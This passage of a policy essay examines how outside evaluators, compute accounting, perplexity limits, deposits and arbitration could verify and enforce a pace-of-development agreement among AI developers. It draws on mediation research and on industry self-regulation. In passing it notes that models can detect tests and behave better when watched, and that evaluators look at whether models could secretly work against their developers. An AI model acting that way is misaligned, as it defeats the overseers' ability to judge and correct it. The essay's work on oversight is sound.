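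| Limit AI-run research | Logs that show a restricted model working on its successor | Staff, evaluators who can read the logs | Days with continuous access, otherwise perhaps never | Only from inside the company |

Even a delayed release leaves some room for cheating. B could let a few large customers use the new model under a confidentiality agreement, or sell a smaller model trained on the new model's answers. The safety agreement has to specify whether these count as a release.

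Test records prove little by themselves, because a company could test a weakened version of the model or stop too soon when trying to make it misbehave. An outside tester should therefore choose which copy of the model to test and repeat the tests. Models can also notice that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects this awareness to increase as models improve (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI, 22 November).

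Nobody can certify that a company's security has no weaknesses left. METR reports that one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American government's testing institute found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but later combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. A security promise is easier to check if it covers a procedure, such as admitting outside attackers twice a year and fixing what they find within 30 days.

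A short list of incident reports can mean that a company is careful or that it is hiding something. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's rivals couldn't have counted these incidents by watching its products. An evaluator can take a random sample of the company's internal alerts and check whether each serious one led to a report.

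### How quickly someone must notice

The earlier example of two equal developers gives a rough standard. Suppose each of them would lose 150 in a disaster, and treat the results in that example as monthly. A then gets C = 37.5 a month if both comply, D = 57.5 if it cheats while B complies, and P = 20 once B has found out and both are racing again. Let δ be the value today of 1 received next month, and T the number of months until B finds out.

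1. Complying forever is worth C/(1 − δ) to A.
2. Cheating brings D for T months and P from then on, which is worth [D(1 − δ^T) + Pδ^T]/(1 − δ).
3. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when δ^T ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 20/37.5, or 0.533. An unreliable check can also deter A. If its chance of catching A is the same every month, that chance has to be at least (1 − δ)(D − C)/[δ(C − P)].

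| δ | Longest time to detection that still deters | Or lowest monthly chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | About 12 months | 6% |
| 0.90 | About 6 months | 13% |
| 0.80 | Under 3 months | 29% |

Ordinary impatience has little effect on how quickly violations must be detected. A company that discounts the future by 10% a year has a monthly discount factor, δ, of about 0.992, and a check that took six years would still deter it. δ also reflects the chance that next month's benefit from complying never comes, because a rival has taken a decisive lead, a developer outside the agreement has caught up, or a disaster has happened. A 10% chance of this each month lowers δ to about 0.89, and detection must then come within five and a half months.

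A faster race makes such an event more likely in any given month, which lowers δ. Pachocki thinks a sudden run of fundamental advances in training models is conceivable as soon as 2027. A company that believes him will put little weight on what an agreement might bring it in 2028. A faster race also raises D, because a month of secret research achieves more. If D rises from 57.5 to 77.5, the limit at δ = 0.90 drops from six months to about three and a half.

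Worse, the cheater may keep the lead it built. If it earns 35 a month after the agreement collapses, instead of 20, then at δ = 0.90 B would have to detect the cheating within about five weeks. Penalties that take away the gain would give B more time.

T also runs until the rivals can react, so it includes more than the time an evaluator needs to spot the problem. If an evaluator takes eight weeks to be sure and the lawyers take another four to approve the wording of its report, those twelve weeks are almost all the time available at δ = 0.80.

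### Reading, testing and listening

In a document audit, the company writes down what it claims and why, and an outsider decides whether the evidence supports the claim. METR (2026) did this for the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers automated research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

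An outsider can evidently publish a finding that the company won't like. But METR's review is dated 8 May, more than two months after the period in the report's title. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not Claude Mythos Preview. An auditor who reads a company's report also depends on the company's good faith. The blogger thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but doesn't see how anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game.

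A shared test is harder to game, because one outside body examines every company in the same way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their companies' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR declared that, except where noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This was a pilot, and it measured risks rather than compliance with an agreement. It is still the best precedent for a mediator, since four rivals, including Meta, accepted the same examiner. By contrast, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both had newer ones on sale by the time they published, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

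Employees usually know about a breach first. More than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so a company that secretly broke a limit on pace would risk its own researchers reporting it. But they may not feel free to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If evaluators depend on what staff tell them, that fear makes their work harder, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

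California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of that law. It probably wouldn't protect someone who revealed only that the company had broken a private promise to wait six weeks. The companies should therefore put the protection in the agreement. Each would give its staff written permission to report a suspected breach to a named outsider and promise not to punish anyone who did so in good faith.

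### Counting chips and computing power

Checking compliance with a limit on training is partly accounting. Chip purchases, electricity bills and invoices for rented servers show how much computing a company could have done, and its internal records should show how it used that capacity. The important figure is how much capacity the records leave unexplained.

Suppose a company has two million chips, each doing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and a frontier model takes 10^27 operations to train. If auditors can't account for 10% of the computing, the company could use that share to train an undeclared model in about 116 days. If they can't account for 2%, the same run would take about 19 months. Careful accounting therefore can't rule out cheating, but it can slow it down enough to give other methods time to detect it.

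Accounting for computing use works much less well when a company runs many small experiments or learns to train an equally good model with half the computing. It also doesn't reveal what a run was for.

Researchers who write about agreements between states have tried to fill this gap with hardware. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to check that the recorded training produces the saved copies. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They warn that much of the technology doesn't exist yet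 or hasn't been seriously tested.

Companies in one country can manage with less verification than states need. States worry about secret data centres on territory they can't enter, and about tampering by a foreign intelligence service. An American developer buys its chips and electricity from other companies, which keep records. It can sign a contract that lets inspectors into its offices, and a court can enforce that contract. Lying to inspectors could amount to fraud, and a listed company that misleads its shareholders about a delay risks a further lawsuit. Researchers also move between developers far more easily than weapons scientists move between rival powers.

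Companies face some obstacles that states don't. A state can spy on a rival, but a developer that spied on a rival would be stealing trade secrets. Anthropic also rents computing power from some of its rivals, so those rivals hold some of the records that would reveal a breach. An outside accountant should collect these records and tell the other companies only whether the totals comply with the agreement.

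Investigators can also compel companies to hand over information that an evaluator can only request. The FTC might be able to demand an evaluator's notes as part of its investigation of AI companies, and a company that fears this may let evaluators write down less. The agreement should set out how an evaluator will respond to such a demand.

### Embedded evaluators so far

Because embedded evaluators work inside a developer, they can in principle use all of these methods and do so quickly. Between September and November, Anthropic and OpenAI appointed seven teams on very different terms:

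| Team | Subject | Access and right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Trial attacks on models, their alignment and their safeguards | Access "comparable to an employee's", with details still open in September; more limited rights than METR has |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with office space, company hardware and internal tools; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
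| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months; selected models and data, approved staff; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Selected records from that run; METR sets its own priorities within it |
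| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models and documents; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access"; works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to what a safety agreement would need. Anthropic says its staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). If Anthropic removes something from a report, METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing what was removed. These terms took some negotiation. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* recounts a Reuters report from days earlier that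 both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaking trade secrets.

METR still can't see customer data, confidential legal advice or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify this. The worry is reasonable, especially since METR now also works inside OpenAI. Even METR's other staff can't see what the embedded team learns. But an evaluator checking a limit on training might well need to know the architecture to tell whether the amount of computing a company declared was plausible.

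OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, are narrower. In September Altman promised "employee-like access". The assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four teams seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the Apollo team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

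Apollo's terms, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, include one useful protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it would also let a company that had broken an agreement delay the news until Apollo found other evidence, although Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

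The more serious gap for rivals is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessments may make OpenAI's models safer, but Anthropic would learn little from them about whether OpenAI was keeping a promise.

A monitor also needs enough people to use the access it gets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A team of six at Anthropic will face the same problem if it has to watch thousands of agents.

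### Who pays the evaluators

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on 18 September about what would make embedded evaluators independent. They said frontier developers shouldn't own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the evaluators' findings.

Accenture doesn't meet the condition on other business. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* describes the money as an investment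 in capacity. The American Conservative's claim that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion is therefore not quite right. Anthropic does pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, but says that in the long term the funding should come from a common pool or from governments.

David Sacks is among the critics who doubt that METR is independent, since it has links to people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives fund it, and Anthropic planned for METR to use its own money there. Both sides could be right, since an investor in Anthropic could donate to METR without being an executive. METR's critical review in May is some evidence that such ties don't make it lenient towards Anthropic. A rival that shares Sacks's suspicion may still want a second evaluator.

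With Goodfire, the concern is a possible takeover. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire evidently values its independence, but the prospect of such a large payout could still influence its judgment.

In all these arrangements the developer chooses who examines it. A convener could have the signatories choose one set of evaluators together, pay them from a common fund and give them the same access at every company. Each month the evaluators would send every company the same short statement about each of the others: it complied, it didn't, or the evaluators couldn't tell. If the evaluators repeatedly couldn't tell whether a company had complied, it would have to let them see more or accept that its rivals no longer trusted it.

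### Measuring capability by perplexity

A limit on capability is harder to check than a waiting period, because the companies must first agree on what to measure. OpenAI's candidate measure is perplexity. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. If three successive tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the log-perplexity would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69)/3, or about 0.92, which is close to GPT-4's score. The perplexity would be e^0.92, or about 2.5, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

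Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as this number falls, though nobody can predict which ones. It also falls whenever training improves, whether people or AI systems did the research and however much computing it took. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a comment from a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and who thinks the number is a much better measure than computing power alone for this reason. Developers can follow it during training, so an evaluator with the training logs could see a model approaching a limit before the model reached it.

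Pachocki lists four problems himself:

- Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores aren't comparable.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after the first stage of training. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows how low it can go, because some text is impossible to predict. Near that floor, small gains in perplexity will mean large gains in intelligence.

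An outside body could solve much of the comparison problem by running every company's model on a secret collection of recent text. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which rivals can't have. The outside body would also have to correct for token length. If A's tokens average four characters and its log-perplexity is 0.80, it scores 0.20 per character. If B's tokens average five characters and its log-perplexity is 0.95, it scores 0.19, so B has the better model despite its higher log-perplexity. Microsoft's AI chief has objected that the laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports. This is true of today's scores. A common test could make them more comparable, but not completely, since a company that trained mostly on code would still do better on code.

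Omitting later training is more damaging. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, perplexity changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became much more useful. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, which he doesn't specify, but these would bring back the problem of tests that models can recognise. The graph may also be less precise than it looks. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used little test data.

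The unknown floor matters for how the companies write a limit. If they allowed each model to improve on the last model's perplexity by the same amount, the limit would loosen over time without anyone changing it.

Companies now try to get their perplexity as low as possible, but a company close to a limit would want a higher score. It could submit an early version of the model, or adjust the model's probabilities to fit the text less well without changing its best guesses. The evaluators would therefore need the original model and its training logs, which companies protect more closely than almost anything else.

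OpenAI's proposal also lacks the terms that an evaluator would check. It doesn't specify which safety milestone would let developers pass the limit, how to measure that milestone, or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Pachocki's example of a milestone, a better way of monitoring a model's reasoning, would need a test, which might be as hard to design as the limit.

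### Checking a speed limit on self-improvement

A speed limit could restrict either how fast a company's AI research advances or what the company may do with its models. Research speed is hard to verify. METR's objections to Anthropic's survey show that even the company can't reliably measure how much its models accelerate its own work, so an outsider can't either. Perplexity isn't a reliable measure because a sudden improvement can have many causes. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's steep gains in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation.

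A restriction on use, such as the waiting period Amodei proposes, is more practical. The company would block the new model from its research systems and log every attempt to use the model there. An embedded evaluator could read these logs, pick research jobs at random and check which model had done the work. With access like METR's at Anthropic, the evaluator could probably detect a large breach within days or weeks, which is fast enough even at a δ of 0.80.

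It would miss smaller ones. A researcher could ask the new model for ideas during an approved safety project and use them elsewhere. The company could also describe a new model as only slightly more capable, so that the wait never began, or train an older model on the new one's answers. To catch these evasions, the evaluators would rely mainly on employees willing to report them. A convener who wants a speed limit should therefore settle the evaluators' access to logs and staff before the companies argue about how many days the wait should last.

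## Holding the agreement together after signing

Mediators help end wars, but the settlements they produce often don't last. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace*, studied international crises between 1918 and 2001 and found that mediation makes it easier at first for the two sides to find acceptable terms, but can leave them with a less durable agreement than they would have reached without it. Researchers can miss the second effect because, as Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) point out, they tend to judge mediation by whether it produces a signed agreement.

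### How pressure wears off

A mediator with leverage can get parties to sign by offering rewards or threatening punishment. Beardsley calls these incentives artificial, because they weaken as the mediator loses influence while the parties' own demands keep changing.

In one version of the earlier two-developer example, A got 35 by complying and 50 by cheating, so a penalty of 20 was enough to deter it. If the penalty is a government threat to cancel contracts, it deters A only while A thinks officials are more than 75% likely to carry it out. A year later, when those officials are busy with something else, A might think the chance is only 50%. Cheating is then worth 40 to A, compared with 35 for complying, so A has a reason to leave.

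*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley et al., 2006) compared three styles of mediation. Mediators who used rewards and threats were the most likely to get a formal agreement, while those who mainly hosted talks and passed on information were the most effective at achieving a lasting reduction in tension. Mediators who proposed terms were not the most effective on either measure.

Beardsley (2013), *Using the Right Tool for the Job*, discusses one peace process in which the mediators used leverage and one in which the mediator had none. Outside governments pressed hard for the 1993 Arusha Accords in Rwanda and promised peacekeepers to guarantee them. After the signing, the mediators lost interest, and the peacekeeping force was slow to arrive and weaker than expected. Extremist militias that the negotiators had deliberately left out then carried out the 1994 genocide. In the Indonesian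 province of Aceh, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari had no rewards or threats to use, but he helped the government and the rebels reach an agreement in 2005 that still holds. However, a tsunami and the army's recent gains had already given both sides reasons to settle, and Beardsley accepts that a mediator without leverage can struggle when the parties have no such reasons.

His rule of thumb is to reserve heavy pressure for stopping mass bloodshed that is under way or about to begin. The White House could reasonably press AI developers to halt a dangerous experiment for two weeks. But a limit on the pace of development that has to last for years should rest on reasons the companies would still have if the president stopped paying attention.

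### Do mediators simply get the harder cases?

In *Overcoming obstacles to peace*, Gartner and Bercovitch (2006) analysed more than 1,400 settlements and found that mediated ones tend to be short-lived, except where nonstate actors took part. They argue this is largely because mediators get the disputes most likely to flare up again anyway. In their view, mediation itself helps because it deals with the underlying issues.

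A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose there are 100 hard disputes and 100 easy ones, and mediators take 80 of the hard ones and 20 of the easy ones. Mediation cuts the failure rate of hard settlements from 50% to 40%, and of easy ones from 10% to 5%. Of the 100 mediated settlements, 33 fail. Of the 100 that the parties reached alone, 18 fail, even though mediation lowered the failure rate for both kinds of dispute.

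The same distortion may affect findings about heavy pressure from mediators. In *The influence of directive strategies on settlement duration*, Gartner reports that a standard analysis finds that pressure has no effect on how long settlements last. He thinks this result is misleading because mediators use pressure in the least promising disputes, which hides its benefits.

Given this objection, Beardsley's findings don't prove that mediation causes relapse. But the objection is less reassuring for AI developers, who would need a mediator mainly because they had failed to agree alone, so theirs would be a hard case too.

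Chen, Lyu and Flint (2024), in *Mediating post-Civil War Peace*, studied 79 agreements that followed civil wars between 1989 and 2011, of which 32 broke down. They estimated that an agreement was about eight times as likely to break down at any given time if a mediator helped to write it and then left than if the parties wrote it and carried it out alone. If a mediator also helped to carry it out, the risk was about a third lower than if the parties did everything themselves.

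These multiples are very imprecise because there are so few cases, and they come from a conference paper. Mediators might also stay mainly where the parties already want peace. Chen and colleagues ran two tests for this, and their main result held in both. The result also matches a common complaint, described in HD Centre's *It ain't over 'til it's over*, that mediators concentrate on getting a deal and then leave.

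AI developers should therefore pay for a mediator for as long as the agreement lasts. Every three months the mediator could visit each company and ask which term has become hardest to keep. If C says privately that it will lose a major customer because of the six-week wait, the mediator has time to look for a solution before C is tempted to cheat.

### Three industries that tried to police themselves

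The American chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. The industry's trade association required all its members to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. One of the association's board members called the arrangement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company graded its own progress, no outsider had to check, and the association expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

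In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested the programme using the toxic emissions that factories must report to the federal government. They studied 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and comparing each factory with others of similar size in the same business. Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme started, and afterwards they improved no faster than non-members. In some tests, members appeared to improve more slowly, but this result was no longer significant after allowing for fixed differences between companies. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half, so anyone who looked only at the members could have credited the programme with a reduction that it probably didn't cause.

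King and Lenox think that poor performers joined to hide their records, because membership made companies look alike to outsiders. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others.

AI developers similarly share a reputation, since an escape at one company raises questions about all of them. An agreement under which each developer wrote its own safety framework and graded itself would closely resemble Responsible Care, and would probably attract companies that cared more about the label than about doing the safety work. This problem would also be harder to expose among AI developers, because King and Lenox could find it only because the law made factories publish their emissions, and AI developers publish nothing comparable.

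Responsible Care later improved. Basta, in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, describes compliance and auditing as mandatory parts of the programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says a federal report partly credited his research with Lenox for the improvement. He has found that effective programmes have impartial checks, a forum where members can change the rules, and campaigners or regulators who can put pressure on members.

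The nuclear industry had stronger checks from the start. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers from other utilities inspects each plant and grades it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

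In 1980 the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns. By the 2000s most reactors went a full year without one. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO, but Joseph Rees, who wrote the best-known study of INPO, judged it highly successful.

Like the utilities, the leading AI developers are few, and an accident at one could badly hurt the others. They could copy the private grades fairly easily. An evaluator would grade each company's security and incident reporting, then present the grades to all the chief executives together, with lawyers in the room. Chief executives who don't mind criticism from campaigners may still dislike coming last in front of their peers.

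AI developers would find the nuclear industry's peer inspections much harder to copy. Regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so a utility lost little by helping another run its plant safely. Google's engineers would learn trade secrets if they inspected OpenAI, so AI developers need independent evaluators. AI developers also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with clear authority to shut down an unsafe model, and no insurer is known to base their premiums on safety grades.

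The Bangladesh Accord on Fire and Building Safety shows how private parties can provide some of this enforcement. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed near Dhaka and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Clothing brands and trade unions signed the five-year agreement the following month. It eventually included more than 200 brands and covered about 1,600 factories. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, provided a neutral chair.

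Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings for each one. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any that refused to make them. By 2018 the factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections.

If the steering committee couldn't settle a dispute, either side could take it to binding arbitration. In 2016 two international union federations brought cases accusing two brands of failing to get their suppliers' factories repaired on time. The arbitrators kept the brands' names confidential. Both brands settled, and one paid $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

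Competing companies can therefore accept binding arbitration over safety, and it can produce results. But unions, not a rival brand, brought both cases. A developer may hesitate to accuse a rival of a breach because the rival might respond by looking for breaches in return. An AI agreement should give someone else the right to start a case, such as the evaluators or a nonprofit that all the signatories accept. The neutral chair would also be worth copying. As chair, the ILO could hold the steering committee together while leaving individual cases to the arbitrators.

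The comparison has limits. The brands were policing their suppliers, and safer factories did little to reduce the brands' sales. No brand could have taken over the clothing market by ignoring the agreement for six weeks. An inspector can also spot a missing fire door much more easily than a researcher's forbidden use of a model.

### How competition wore down Anthropic's pledge

AI developers face stronger competitive pressure than companies did in any of these industries, and one developer has already dropped a safety promise because of it. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety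 procedures couldn't keep up. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a third version of the policy without the pledge to pause.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models. According to Futurism, he said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the new system as replacing a single trigger with a set of more flexible responses. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and promised more transparency about its decisions.

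*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, points out that the policy had always said Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. But the blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless.

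The insider is right about the text of the pledge, but the critics are right about its effect, because rivals could never have relied on it when Anthropic alone decided whether they had done enough. Anthropic's reasons and its June offer fit an assurance problem, but they also fit a company that would have found a reason to continue whatever its rivals did. A shared agreement would help to show which is true, because Anthropic could no longer say it was holding back alone.

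A convener should let companies leave for stated reasons, but have someone else judge whether those reasons apply. In the six-week agreement between A, B and C, for example, adjudicators decide whether to shorten the wait if an outsider releases a comparable model.

### Where the six-week agreement could break

The most likely problem is a disputed breach. Suppose B uses its new model to find flaws in the software that runs its experiments. B calls this security work, but A calls it research on a more capable successor. The agreement could collapse in the five days before the adjudicators rule if A decides that B has cheated and starts using its own new model for research. The agreement should forbid retaliation before a ruling, and penalties should be proportional to the breach. If B misused the model for ten days, the adjudicators might add 20 days to its next wait.

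A secret breach does more damage, especially if the evaluators find it only after B has built a lead. The penalty would then have to take away what B gained, so the adjudicators could bar B from releasing the misused model, or any model built with its help, for a period as long as the breach. Giving B a reason to confess would also help. Under the Justice Department's leniency policy, the first cartel member to confess can avoid prosecution, which makes each member worry that another will confess first. A safety agreement could likewise let a company keep most of its deposit if it reports its own breach, but take the whole deposit if the evaluators find the breach first.

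A signatory that falls behind is harder to deal with, because it may have kept every promise. Suppose C's models come out 12 weeks after those of A and B. C has little to gain from a wait that preserves the gap, and its investors will ask why it stays. One remedy is to exempt any new model that only matches those already on sale from the six-week wait. C could then skip the wait while A and B observed it. If nothing else changed, C would gain six weeks in each generation and catch up after two. A and B might dislike this, but the alternative is that C leaves and they lose the agreement as well as part of their lead. The exemption shouldn't cover safety tests, since whether a model is dangerous doesn't depend on which of them developed it.

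Newcomers and developers of open models can undo the agreement without being party to it. If open developers kept their present speed, one six-week wait would use up about a third of the closed models' estimated four-month lead over open ones, and three in a row would use up all of it. Open developers might slow down too, because some of them learn from the leaders' models, but A, B and C can't count on that.

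The signatories should invite other developers to join before the text is final. Any developer should also be able to join later on published terms, with tests that a small company can afford. Some will still refuse, as Walmart and Gap did when they stayed out of the Bangladesh Accord and set up a separate scheme for their own suppliers that didn't give unions an equal share of control. That scheme was better than nothing, and AI developers could accept an outsider that lets the same evaluators test its models before release. Only a law is likely to work on an outsider that refuses even this.

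A change of government can remove both the pressure that produced an agreement and its legal protection. In a business review letter, for example, the Justice Department states only what it intends at the time. A hostile host government can also do harm. After a long dispute in the Bangladeshi courts, the Bangladesh Accord handed its work there in 2020 to a new body in which local factory owners also have seats. AI developers should write their agreement so that, if a new administration withdraws its protection for joint delays, they suspend only the six-week wait and keep the terms on incident reports, tests and security. They should also avoid naming a particular official or task force as the only one who can call a meeting.

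### What can enforce a voluntary promise

Companies that sign a contract can sue each other for breaking it. But one company would find it hard to prove how much money it lost because another used a model three weeks early, and a court case could outlast several generations of models. American courts also generally refuse to enforce contracts that violate antitrust law, so any joint limit on releases or the pace of development needs legal clearance before anyone can rely on it in court.

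Arbitration is faster and more private. Under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, courts in more than 170 countries will generally enforce an arbitrator's award, which would matter if a foreign developer joined. The companies could give the three adjudicators in the six-week agreement the formal powers of arbitrators, including the power to order B to stop using a model. If B ignored the order, A could ask a court to enforce it without rearguing the whole case.

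A deposit avoids having to collect money from a company that has already cheated. To deter a breach, it must be at least as large as the gain from cheating divided by the chance of being caught. By the rough estimate given earlier, a six-week delay might cost Anthropic $2.6 billion in a quarter. If skipping the delay gained that much and the chance of being caught were 50%, the deposit would have to be at least $5.2 billion. That is about 4% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June, but it could be far too much for a smaller developer, so the amount should depend on revenue. American courts may also refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the harm, so the contract should explain how the companies calculated the amount.

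Suppliers of computing power, such as cloud companies, could reserve the right in their terms to suspend a training run if the adjudicators found that it broke the agreement. Suspension would be one of the few penalties that take effect immediately. It would also be dangerous, since some of Anthropic's suppliers are its competitors, and none of them should be able to cut off a rival on suspicion alone. Large customers could demand a recent statement from the evaluators before renewing a contract. Each supplier or customer would have to decide independently, because a joint boycott raises its own antitrust problems.

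The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order to settle charges that it had misled users about privacy. It paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating that order. A developer that advertised a six-week wait and secretly skipped it could face a similar case, if the promise mattered to its customers. But the promise has to be definite. Deception would be hard to prove if the company had said only that it "will aim to" do something, the wording the White House used in its deadlines for the Accord. The FTC would also struggle to act against a company that openly announced its withdrawal, as Anthropic did in February.

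### Law as a floor

A law can keep part of an agreement in force after a signatory leaves, and can bind developers that never signed. Suppose signatory C has to spend 20 to keep all the terms of an agreement, and 12 of this goes to measures that a law already requires. C would save only 8 by leaving, and a developer that never signed would have to spend the 12 as well.

California has gone furthest towards setting such a floor. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Together they could settle who counts as an independent auditor, which the Accord leaves open.

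On 18 November Newsom published recommendations that go much further, as Random Lengths News reports in an article that closely follows the governor's own account:

- The state would set baseline standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and use.
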